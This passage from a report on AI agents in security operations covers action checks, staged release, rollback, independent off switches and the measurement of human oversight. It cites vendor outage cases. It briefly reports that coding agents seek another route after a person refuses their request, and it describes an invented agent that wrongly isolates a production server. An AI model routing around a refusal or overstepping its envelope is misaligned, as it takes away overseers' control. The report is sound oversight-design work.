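Vendors quote much higher numbers. Simbian, the vendor behind *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, claims 95% accuracy in its customers' production environments, according to SecurityBrief US. Simbian explains the gap by saying that a language model needs a "harness", software that guides its work and supplies outside intelligence. This is plausible, because sorting alerts with good tools is much easier than searching raw logs without them. But Simbian sells such a harness, so both the low benchmark score and the high production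 figure help its business.

Accuracy is a poor measure for this purpose. In the SOC with 20 attacks among 100,000 alerts, a tool that judged every alert harmless would be 99.98% accurate but miss all 20 attacks. A tool with 95% accuracy would misjudge 5,000 alerts a day. Simbian's figure may come from a much smaller and more balanced set of alerts, but a buyer who doesn't know the mix can't use it to estimate the number of wrong isolations.

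Microsoft's 99% and the 61–72% in *LEGION* are also compatible, because Microsoft's detectors act only when the evidence is very strong, while the *LEGION* agents had to report on every case. One of those agents might also reach 99% if it acted only on its surest findings, but it would then act on fewer attacks.

Microsoft has announced benchmarks built around the threats in each customer's own environment, which would make such comparisons more useful. A buyer can already ask for a month of audit mode on its own network, with its own analysts judging each proposed action. If the tool proposes 30 isolations in that month and all are correct, the buyer can rule out an error rate above about 10%. To justify a stricter claim, the buyer would need a longer trial or the vendor's case counts.

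## Limits, staged release and rollback at the moment of action

A tool with 99% precision gets one action in a hundred wrong, and nobody can tell in advance which one. A few checks between the tool's verdict and the action can stop some of these mistakes and limit the damage from the rest. Fixed software outside the agent should run the checks, because an agent that has misjudged an alert may also misjudge whether it is safe to act.

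### Five checks before an action

1. Is the action inside the agent's operating envelope? If not, a person decides.
2. Is maintenance under way on the target? If it is, or if the software can't get a current answer, the agent may only give advice.
3. Do two independent signals point to an attack? If only one does, the agent takes a milder step or asks a person.
4. Would the action exceed the cap on actions per hour? If so, the agent stops and calls someone.
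5. Can staff undo the action within a set time, and have they practised doing so? If not, a person decides.

If the action passes all five, the agent carries it out and starts a timer.

Kang and colleagues describe an invented case that shows why one check is not enough. An agent detects mass renaming of files on a critical application server, which is typical of ransomware. It isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account that the application uses to log in. But the renaming is part of an approved bulk migration, and the isolation takes down a service that customers use. In their audit, the logs, the human override and the rollback all pass, and the action fails only because nobody had written the migration window into the envelope.

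With a few more invented details, the five checks would go like this:

| Check | What the software finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | A production server, which the agent may isolate only with approval | Ask a person |
| Maintenance | The change calendar shows a migration until 4 a.m. | Advice only |
| Two signals | File names are changing, but the contents are still readable and the backups are intact | Ask a person |
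| Cap | No other isolation this hour | Pass |
| Rollback | Staff can reconnect the server in minutes, but nobody has practised resuming a half-finished migration | Ask a person |

In practice the software would stop at the envelope check. The later checks matter when an earlier one lets a mistake through. If the migration team had forgotten to fill in the calendar, as happened at the hospital, the maintenance check would pass. If the organisation had widened the envelope so that the agent could isolate production servers during a ransomware attack, the envelope check might also pass. But the agent would still lack a second signal and a practised rollback.

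The checks delay the response when an attack is real. Ransomware can strike during a migration, and an attacker who has read the change calendar may choose that night on purpose. Asking a person must therefore trigger an immediate phone call, and the agent needs a milder action to take in the meantime. It could suspend only the account that is renaming the files, which would interrupt the migration but leave the customer service running.

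Maintenance of security tools can set off such alerts. In May 2026, N-able's *Advisory* (2026) reported that a new version of SentinelOne's endpoint agent was flagging parts of the previous version as ransomware, which could trigger automated responses depending on a customer's settings. Checking the maintenance calendar would help here only if it included upgrades to the security tools themselves.

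### Making the checks work

The maintenance check depends on someone telling the security team about changes. In May 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other partners published guidance on SIEM and SOAR platforms. CISA's *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation* introduces the set, and the Australian centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) has the fullest advice on automated response. The agencies warn that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and isolate systems. They want an accountable owner to authorise changes to the platform, and they recommend that the SIEM's owner sit on the organisation's change control board, which approves changes to its systems. The owner would then hear about a migration before it started.

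The agencies also point out that a failed query often returns nothing, which staff can mistake for a sign that there is nothing to report. A maintenance check can fail in the same way. If the connection to the change calendar breaks, the software finds no maintenance entries and lets the agent act. The software should require proof that the calendar is working, such as an update within the past hour, before it lets the agent act.

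The agencies consider SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations that have no SIEM, have only just set one up, or lack an experienced security team. They would also involve legal or risk specialists, as well as developers to work out how an automated response would affect software built in-house. This is a lot to ask of a small company, but a company has little basis for letting software isolate a server if it doesn't know which services depend on that server.

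Requiring two signals helps only if they can fail separately. Suppose each signal wrongly fires on 1% of harmless cases. If the signals are independent, both fire on 0.01% of those cases. If a tenth of each signal's false alarms come from a shared cause, such as a threat feed that both use, both fire on about 0.11%, or eleven times as many. Requiring a second signal also slows some responses. If each signal independently detects 95% of real attacks, both detect only about 90%, so the agent leaves one attack in ten to a person instead of one in twenty.

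A sensible cap on how many laptops the agent can isolate depends on how fast staff can release them. Two technicians who each need ten minutes to check and release a laptop can release 12 an hour. If the company doesn't want anyone to wait more than two hours, the agent should never have more than 24 laptops isolated at once. An hourly cap of 12 would match the technicians' release rate. Without a cap, if a bad update made 2,000 laptops look infected, the same technicians would need about a week of round-the-clock work to release them all.

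During a real outbreak, a cap of 12 could leave hundreds of infected laptops connected. When the agent reaches the cap, it should call someone who can raise it for that incident in a single step. An attacker could also use up the cap by setting off a dozen false alarms on unimportant laptops. Separate caps for different groups of machines make this harder.

The cap must apply to the number of machines or accounts affected, since one command can affect thousands. In another invented case from Kang and colleagues, maintenance leaves a clock wrong, so one-time login codes stop matching. An agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation. A limit of 12 commands an hour would have allowed this, because the agent needed only one. During maintenance or a clock fault, Kang and colleagues would have the agent use milder measures, such as slowing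 down login attempts or asking users for further proof of identity.

### Timers and exclusion lists

Microsoft says that Defender's automatic isolation cuts off a compromised device within seconds, which leaves nobody time to object. According to a press article reposted on longform.social, Microsoft describes the isolation as scoped to the incident and time-limited, which restricts how long a mistake can last. The device also stays connected to security services.

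How long the timer should run depends on how soon someone can investigate. The payment server from the earlier cost example loses $250,000 for each hour offline. A one-hour timer would cut the cost of a wrongful isolation from $500,000 to $250,000. If acting at once still saved $2 million in a real attack, the threshold for acting alone would fall from 20% to 11%. But someone must investigate within the hour, or the timer will reconnect a server that an attacker may still control. The agent should therefore call a second person well before the timer runs out.

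Staff may also need to reach an isolated machine to repair it. Microsoft's *Isolation exclusions* describes a feature that lets them exempt chosen programs or addresses, such as a remote repair tool, from the isolation. An attacker might use the same exemptions, so the list should be short.

Microsoft advises against excluding whole machines or accounts from automatic action. Such exclusions can remove more protection than customers expect. Microsoft cautions that excluding a group of devices from Defender's automated responses also affects automated investigation, and that an excluded user account stays active even if Defender detects ransomware or a hijacked mailbox. Trend Micro, another security vendor, lets customers exclude machines from one type of response at a time. Its exclusions apply wherever in the console someone triggers the response, so an analyst who wants to isolate an excluded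 server may first have to remove the exclusion.

The names of settings can mislead too. Microsoft explains that attack disruption can act without approval at Defender's "Semi" automation level, although the name suggests that a person must approve each action. To exempt a group of devices, the customer has to choose the level with no automated response.

Whether to exclude a server from automatic isolation depends on how quickly a person can approve isolating it. Suppose Defender would wrongly isolate the payment server once every five years, at a cost of $500,000, or $100,000 a year, and would stop a real attack there once every ten years. If approval is slow, isolating the server immediately saves $2 million in that attack, or $200,000 a year, so the exclusion costs twice as much as it saves. If an approver always answers within five minutes, immediate isolation saves only $100,000, or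 $10,000 a year, and the exclusion is worthwhile.

### Four failures and the missing checks

The five checks apply to actions that pass through a central control point. A lot of security software also acts locally as soon as a machine receives a new detection rule, and a central cap can't count those actions. The main protection against a bad rule is staged release, in which the vendor sends an update to a small share of machines, watches for trouble, and then widens the release in steps.

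Of the four failures below, Cloudflare's began in the system that supplied an AI model with its inputs, and the other three involved ordinary rules, data feeds and updates. As far as the companies' accounts show, none of the four resulted from a wrong AI judgement.

#### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, the software on each customer's computer, receives two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor went first to CrowdStrike's staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection content, which sets the behaviour the sensor looks for, had no such stages. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied on a stress test in March, an automated validator and earlier successful releases when it released the faulty content. That release caused the outage that led to Delta's lawsuit.

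Since February, CrowdStrike's sensor had supplied only 20 values to a new type of detection rule that had 21 input fields. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that all 12 automated test cases, and the rules in the first releases, accepted any value in the 21st field. The sensor therefore never had to read that field, and nobody noticed the mismatch. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value there. The validator passed the rule because it assumed the sensor would supply 21 values. The sensor then tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

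A simple check in the sensor on the number of values would have prevented the crash, and staged release would have limited it. If CrowdStrike had sent the update first to 1% of the more than eight million computers that crashed, and stopped there, about 80,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since added both safeguards and lets customers decide when and where to install new content. Its engineers write the rules in this content, which the company describes as separate from the sensor's AI. The computers crashed before the new rule could produce a verdict.

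#### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its machine-learning models scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers can block requests based on the score. Every few minutes, Cloudflare sends its whole network a new feature file, which lists the traits the model uses. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused the query that builds this file to return duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The file usually listed about 60 features, but the new one exceeded the software's limit of 200, and the software failed across the network.

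Customers on Cloudflare's newer system got error pages. The older system kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers with rules against bots blocked large numbers of real visitors. These false positives came from the bad file, not from the model misjudging visitors.

An automated test detected the problem three minutes after customers' traffic began to fail, but the team took about two more hours to become confident of the cause. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each run of the query could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence, and staff suspected an attack.

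Cloudflare had not tested the file before the software used it or released it in stages. It had given the file less scrutiny because its own systems produced it. By May 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most configuration changes gradually and reversing them automatically if the network's health worsened. If the bot software can't read a new file, it now keeps using the old one or, if there is no old one, lets the traffic through.

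#### SentinelOne, February 2026

SentinelOne's failure on 2 February 2026 did involve a wrong verdict, which came from an outside supplier's reputation feed, a service that rates files as safe or harmful. According to SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026), the feed misclassified one harmless file, which set off alerts for customers in several regions. Where customers had turned on enforcement, SentinelOne's software also cut some machines off from the network. The company corrected its own reputation data and sent every machine an instruction to accept the file. Just under four hours passed between its notice at 17:10 UTC and the all-clear.

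The software didn't require a second, independent signal before quarantining the file. A feed can give every customer the same wrong rating, so 10,000 alerts about one file may be only one piece of evidence. If the software had also required suspicious behaviour on the machine, most affected customers would probably have had alerts but no quarantines. A cap on automatic quarantines would have limited the remaining damage. SentinelOne doesn't mention any judgement by its own AI, though it doesn't explain how the supplier misclassified the file.

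#### Microsoft Defender, May 2026

In early May 2026, administrators found that Microsoft Defender had removed DigiCert root certificates from some Windows machines. Windows uses root certificates to decide which websites and programs are genuine, so removing one can make legitimate software look untrustworthy. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that Defender had rated two certificates a "severe" threat and quarantined them.

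The error followed a real attack in which criminals obtained certificates from DigiCert that made malicious programs look legitimate. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that Microsoft added a detection to protect customers quickly but made it too broad. Some organisations took the alerts for real infections and rebuilt whole systems. This was unnecessary because a later Defender update restored the certificates Defender had removed. DigiCert's Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, attributes the removal to Microsoft's detection logic. None of these accounts mentions an AI model.

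The missing check was an effective comparison with a list of known-good items, which should include widely used root certificates. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* explains that the company can issue such updates several times a day, so it can't give each one the weeks of testing that its monthly software updates get. Instead, it releases them in stages, starting with its own devices. It also keeps these updates out of the core of Windows so that a mistake is less likely to crash the machine, which may be why Defender's error was much easier to repair than CrowdStrike's. But a staged release stops an error only if someone is watching for the right symptom, and a missing certificate is less obvious than a crash.

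#### What staging can catch

Customers can add their own release stages, within limits. Microsoft lets them delay Defender's monthly updates by 48 hours on critical machines. Its settings for daily detection updates don't include this delay, but customers can install those updates less often on important servers. However, a server that receives new detections two days late is less protected against new attacks in the meantime.

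A customer's own test group will also miss many false positives. Suppose a new rule wrongly flags a file that exists on one machine in 10,000. A test group of 1,000 machines has about a 10% chance of including that file, while a group of 30,000 has a 95% chance. Few companies have that many machines, so they depend on the vendor's staged release to catch false positives on rare files.

These four cases can't show how often AI judgements cause outages. Vendors publish detailed accounts when thousands of customers notice a failure, but if an agent wrongly isolates one company's server, the error may never become public. But an agent relies on the same feeds, sensors and updates as older tools, so it can fail in all of these ways as well as through its own mistakes. An audit of its verdicts would miss most of these weaknesses.

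### Rollback and an independent off switch

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but this helped only the computers that had not yet received it. The others went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of sensors were online on 29 July, ten days after the crash. A rollback plan therefore has to cover repairing the affected machines as well as withdrawing the change that harmed them.

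Kang and colleagues propose rules that require a rehearsed rollback for every reversible action. The rollback instructions list the systems that depend on the target, the order in which to restore them, the permissions staff need and a test to confirm that everything works again. Staff time the rehearsal from the start of the rollback until the system is back in a safe state. If the limit is 15 minutes and the rehearsal takes 40, the agent loses its authority to act alone until staff pass a new test.

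Reversing the agent's action is often the easiest part of recovery. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how an analyst can release a device from isolation or re-enable an account from the incident page. Restarting whatever the isolation interrupted may take much longer, and recovery can cause new problems. When Cloudflare restored its feature file, a backlog of login attempts overloaded its customer dashboard for most of an hour.

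Other software can also undo a correct action by accident. Some companies run a script that regularly makes sure every current employee has an active account. Microsoft warns that such a script could reactivate an account that Defender has disabled during an attack. Before letting an agent disable accounts, a team should look for scripts like this and test the agent with them.

The off switch for an automated security tool must still work when the tool fails. During Cloudflare's November outage, most customers couldn't log in to its dashboard because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had also failed. A customer whose bot rules were blocking real visitors would have struggled to turn those rules off. SentinelOne had a worldwide outage in May 2025 after a software flaw deleted critical network routes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A customer that can stop a tool only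 through the vendor's console may be unable to stop it during such an outage.

Kang and colleagues therefore require at least two independent ways to halt an agent. One can be the tool's own stop button. As the other, the customer could disable the agent's account in the customer's identity system. This may not be enough, because many systems keep accepting a session that is already open. Staff also have to end the agent's sessions and cancel any queued actions. Software that acts locally on each machine needs a different switch, such as a setting the customer can send through its device-management system. The people who use these switches need emergency accounts that the agent can't disable.

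Cloudflare had a similar weakness internally. Its engineers used its own products to reach the systems they needed to repair, and only a few people could use the emergency routes. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend regular exercises to confirm that a SOAR platform responds to alerts as intended. Those exercises are also a good time to test the off switch.

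Customers that bypass a failed security tool also need to roll back the bypass, which can leave a website without the protection it had before. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organisations, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether anyone planned to reverse them.

Safeguards can fail like any other software. Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026, which it traces to a change made under its own safety programme to replace a risky manual procedure with an automated one (Cloudflare, 2026). New caps, timers and off switches therefore also need a staged release, starting on machines that the organisation can do without for an afternoon.

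## Human approval and supervision

Each of the five checks can refer a decision to a person. This helps only if the person has time to look at the case, has enough information to judge it, and is willing to disagree with the agent.

### Before, during and after an action

Human oversight takes three forms. An approver must authorize an action before the agent takes it. A supervisor watches an agent that acts on its own and can interrupt it. A reviewer examines completed actions and can't prevent the first harm, but the review can lead to a reversal or tighter limits.

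| Form | Must see | Must know | Must be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The target, the evidence, what the action will interrupt, and whether staff can undo it | What the target does for the business and what is normal for it | Refuse, choose a milder action or ask for more evidence |
| Supervision | Actions under way, how many machines they affect, and the agent's current limits | When to step in | Stop the agent in time, by a route that doesn't depend on it |
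| Review | The full record of each action, and a sample of the alerts the agent closed | How the case turned out, including users' complaints | Reverse the action and have the agent's authority reduced |

Kang and colleagues argue that a dashboard doesn't count as oversight unless a qualified person can understand an action and override it in time. Many approval prompts don't meet this standard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about general-purpose AI agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do.

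A clear prompt may still leave out the fact the approver needs to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The approver would not have learned about the migration even from an accurate request to isolate the hospital's records server.

### How many approvals fit in a shift

An analyst who spends four minutes on each request can handle 120 in an eight-hour shift without a break. If 160 arrive, the analyst has to either leave 40 for the next shift or approve some with little or no examination.

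Delays start well before 120, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly four minutes, standard queueing theory gives these averages:

| Requests per shift | Wait before the analyst starts | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| 60 | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 108 | 18 minutes | 22 minutes |

The payment server in the earlier cost example needed an approver who answers within five minutes. An analyst who receives about 40 requests a shift, a third of the nominal capacity, can answer in five minutes on average.

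Overload also makes decisions worse. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by the share of alerts left uninvestigated, the false-positive rate, and the drop in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift. Under their definition, fatigue sets in when any of these passes a limit chosen by the SOC. If an analyst's accuracy fell from 90% at 9 a.m. to 78% at 4 p.m., a log of approvals wouldn't show the 12-percentage-point drop.

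Some users of other AI agents cope with too many approval prompts by dismissing them. In a study described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and three said they read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A SOC that gives an agent more authority because analysts always approve its requests may be responding to their fatigue.

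### How analysts use AI at work

Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, sent 3,090 queries to OpenAI's GPT-4. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) found that 31% of the queries were about computer commands, mostly what a command does, and 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. The researchers infer that analysts want evidence and prefer to decide for themselves.

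The set-up may explain part of that result. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's internal systems, and analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data, so it was badly placed to judge an alert. An agent that investigates alerts gives a verdict even when nobody asks for one. The study also has no data on whether the analysts' decisions improved. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, took part in the research and plans a follow-up using two years of data, according to its *AI cybersecurity study*.

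Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied an agent that delivers verdicts. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC during 14 months of fieldwork and built an agent that could look things up but not change anything. Six experienced SOC colleagues then used it on 108 tickets. They reused its text in 91% of their reports, but kept its verdict in 67% and its recommended action in 69%. In the 34 tickets where they did not keep the recommended action, they deleted it and recommended none.

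The analysts often had context that the agent lacked. Fifteen of the alerts that the agent marked as uncertain involved a kind of network tunnel that is normal at a university where students run their own devices, and the analysts closed them as harmless.

They downgraded eight of the agent's 30 hostile verdicts, while the published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its harmless ones. Those 38 may all have been right, but no independent analyst rechecked them.

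Ease of checking strongly affected whether analysts used the agent. In its first four weeks, they tried it on three tickets. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which the language model could not have made up, and by the last four weeks analysts were using it on 48% of all tickets. The three most frequent users had median times of 8 to 21 minutes per ticket, including interruptions. At that pace, an analyst could complete between 23 and 63 tickets in a shift, though these were whole investigations rather than approvals.

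Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. When asked to rate five risks of language models, the practitioners put over-reliance highest in almost all interviews, ahead of invented facts. They attributed over-reliance to time pressure, exhaustion, inexperience, fluent explanations, and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine shares the decision. One SOC manager said that people could repeatedly skip reviews because the tool works, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check.

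These are perceptions rather than measurements. Most interviewees also wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That protects against missed attacks, but each extra false alarm uses some of the approver's 120 slots.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving an unjustified isolation. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag.

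*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft trial in which 167 security professionals each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Fifty-two worked without AI, 56 saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's agent, and the rest got the emails in the agent's order without being told that it was involved. In each queue, the researchers had falsely labelled one attack as harmless and one harmless email as an attack. The group without AI judged the same kinds of email with no labels.

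| Email | Analysts wrong without AI | Analysts wrong after seeing the false label |
|---|---|---|
| Attack labelled harmless | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless email labelled an attack | 48% | 54% |

The false "harmless" label clearly misled people. The effect of the false alarm was not statistically significant, but Bono's conclusion that analysts don't rubber-stamp hostile verdicts is too strong, because with 50 to 60 people in each group, the trial could not rule out an increase of 20 percentage points.

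The absolute figures matter more than the difference to someone deciding whether to require approval. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts confirmed 88% of its correct hostile verdicts and 54% of its false ones. Suppose an agent proposes 100 isolations, of which 80 are right. Approvers who behaved like those analysts would approve about 70 of the right ones and 11 of the wrong ones. The share of isolations that were justified would rise from 80% to 87%, but about ten justified isolations would be blocked. Approvers who know their own network may well do better than outside analysts sorting email in a single session, but a SOC should check this before it counts approval as a strong safeguard.

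Because analysts mostly agreed when the agent judged an email harmless, Bono recommends letting the agent close such emails without review. With this change, analysts found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, or 3.1 times under pessimistic assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of attacks. But nobody then looks for the attacks the agent misses, so a SOC that does this needs analysts to recheck a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the agent's verdict.

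Other trials report large average gains. Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA study finds AI improves analyst accuracy speed and consistency* (2025) reports that analysts using AI investigated 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate in a study of over 140 people. The alliance ran the study with Dropzone AI, which sells such a tool. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024), on an earlier Microsoft trial, reports a 35% gain in accuracy and a 30% reduction in time. These averages support using an assistant but give little evidence of how well people catch its mistakes.

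The size of automation bias varies a good deal in other fields. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence for it was weaker where experts did their real work. Training may help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the odds of following wrong AI advice on an easy identification task were about 60% lower for a US Military Academy sample than for the general public.

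*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. A SOC builds this bias into its tools if approving takes one click and refusing requires a written justification. *Trusting the Tool* cites two remedies from earlier research: making the AI's answer easy to verify, and having people decide before they see it. The second is too slow for every approval, but it suits the sample of closed alerts.

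### Measuring oversight

Kang and colleagues turn the availability of a human into a number, which they call the intervention probability:

P_int(s, t) = Pr[qualified override within τ | s, t]

Here s is the agent's control state, t is the time, and τ is the time limit for an override. If a qualified person stopped the agent within five minutes in 34 of 40 night-time drills, the estimate for nights is 85%. A SOC needs separate figures for nights and weekends, because the overall average can be good even when nobody is at the desk on some shifts.

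They also measure override latency, the time an override takes, and require its 95th percentile to fall within the limit, because an average can hide slow overrides. If 94 of 100 overrides take two minutes and six take 40, the average is just over four minutes, but the 95th percentile is 40. Attempts that nobody answers have to count as late, or the figure will leave out the worst cases.

In an override drill, the agent starts a harmless action on a test machine at an unannounced hour, and the team times how long the person on duty takes to stop it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends separately timing when somebody acknowledges the call and when that person has competent control. If an analyst answers in 30 seconds but needs 12 minutes to find the right console, the override time is 12 minutes. The paper also recommends recording what the agent does during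 the delay.

Approval speed alone is weak evidence of good supervision, since a fast reviewer may be approving everything. The same paper argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real level of autonomy is higher than the policy states. It proposes planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and using software to block any planted action that a reviewer approves. The catch rate is the share of planted recommendations that reviewers reject. Because a reviewer who rejects everything would have a perfect catch rate, the test also has to track how often reviewers reject correct recommendations.

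Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. A team that catches 15 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 75%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. Planted errors should also be rare, because reviewers who expect them will look harder than usual.

Comparing the ordinary rejection rate with the error rate found in audits is an easier way to spot signs that approvers are missing errors. Suppose audits show that 5% of an agent's proposals are wrong, and approvers reject 0.2% of all proposals. Even if every rejection is justified, approvers are stopping at most one error in 25.

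When an agent waits only five minutes for an objection before it acts, oversight depends on how often a qualified person responds in time and how often that person recognises a wrong action. If the person responds in time in 90% of cases and recognises 46% of wrong actions, the rate in Bono's trial, oversight stops about 41% of wrong actions. Records of both measures would also be useful evidence in a dispute about a locked account.

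### The case against approving each action

Some security executives think human approval is outdated. At the RSAC conference in March 2026, Francis deSouza of Google Cloud argued that a human in the loop is too slow for many defensive processes when the attacker uses AI agents, according to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026). Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, added that human review doesn't scale, and that security teams rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour. PayPal already responds without a person in some high-confidence cases. In *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls*, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks compares a reviewer who checks ten outputs a day and can read them closely with one who faces 100,000 and approves whatever arrives.

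Others at the conference disagreed. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx doubted that an organisation too immature to expand its own staff was ready to let AI control its security. David Boda of Nationwide Building Society would not let an agent lead his defences today, but wants to make it possible.

Randall Degges of the software company Snyk suggested logging the AI's decisions, having people review whether they would have made the same ones, and removing the person as agreement approaches 100%. This works only if the reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Otherwise automation bias raises the agreement rate, and the AI is given more autonomy because people have stopped checking it.

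The main reply to the executives is that people should approve policies and exceptional actions, while software handles routine cases within those policies. Coding tools already work partly this way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach, cut approval prompts in its coding tool by 84%. A similar cut would reduce 240 requests a shift to 38, about as many as one analyst can answer with an average response time of five minutes or less.

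A permission set in advance may not fit a later context, as happened at the hospital. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents that found this weakness. Agents may also look for another route when someone refuses a request, and *Let the Agent Do It?* reports this behavior in coding agents. If an analyst refuses a request to isolate a server, the agent might disable the account that the server depends on. A refusal should therefore cover the intended effect as well as the particular command.

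### One analyst at 3 a.m.

If an agent finds signs of ransomware on 28 laptops, a file server and the payment server within a few minutes, a lone analyst who spends four minutes approving each isolation will need two hours to approve all 30. The FBI has seen attackers go from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Approving the payment server's isolation first protects it, but ransomware can keep spreading among the laptops.

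Under an approved policy with the hourly cap of 12 laptops described earlier, the agent isolates 12 laptops at once and asks the analyst to decide about the payment server, the file server and raising the cap. These three decisions take 12 minutes in total.

Suppose a faulty detection update caused the same 30 alerts. With case-by-case approval, an attentive analyst might notice the pattern before anything goes offline, but a tired one might approve everything. Under the policy, 12 laptops are wrongly isolated whatever the analyst does. This is tolerable at 3 a.m., when few people are using them. The request to raise the cap is more dangerous, because one click would isolate the other 16 laptops. The request should show what the cases have in common, such as the same file rating from the same feed.

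The analyst may also fail to answer. With case-by-case approval, nothing then happens at all. The policy at least contains 12 laptops, but the payment server still depends on a person. In the earlier example, waiting during a real attack cost $100,000 if approval took five minutes and $2 million if it was slow. If the analyst answers in time on 80% of nights, the average cost of waiting is

0.8 × $100,000 + 0.2 × $2,000,000 = $480,000

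If a wrongful isolation still costs $500,000, the agent should act alone when the probability of a real attack exceeds 51%. If the agent also calls a backup who answers 80% of the time, independently of the analyst, the chance that somebody answers rises to 96%. The average cost of waiting then falls to $176,000, and the threshold for acting alone rises to 74%.

Requiring two people to approve makes timely approval less likely. With two people on call, both answer in time on only 64% of nights. With three, the chance of reaching at least two is 90%. Kang and colleagues want dual approval for isolating production systems, so a SOC that adopts their rule needs more people on call.

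The executives are therefore right about the laptops, because one person can't approve actions on them quickly enough. Their case is weaker for the payment server, where a single decision takes four minutes if the agent reaches someone who can make it.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

Approving policies and judging exceptional cases takes experience, which analysts have usually gained by working through routine alerts, the work AI is taking over first. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues compared the likely loss of skill to people no longer being able to read a paper map, and feared a SOC that could not function without its models. Some interviewees thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought models helped juniors most. Two organisations had already given new staff AI tools to learn from. One interviewee was pleased that juniors now asked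 the tool instead of their seniors. This saves time but gives seniors fewer chances to teach.

Evidence on whether relying on AI weakens analysts' skills is so far indirect. In the university SOC, one analyst said near the end of the study, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," but also said that the tool left more time to examine tickets in depth, which might build skill. Bono found that analysts with no more than a year's experience caught 8–9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than others, and suggests that juniors spend more of their day on such emails. If so, the skill depends on practice, and seniors who stop practising may lose it. None of these studies tested how well the same analysts worked without AI before and after they came to rely on it.

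A SOC can reserve some routine alerts for people to investigate by hand. At the 75 minutes per alert reported in Prophet's survey, five alerts a week would take each junior analyst just over six hours. Some of these can be alerts that the agent has already closed, with its verdict hidden, so that the training also helps to find missed attacks. When the team rehearses switching the agent off, it can test its unaided skill by leaving the agent off for an afternoon and counting how many alerts people investigate correctly.

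## Detecting drift in detection tools

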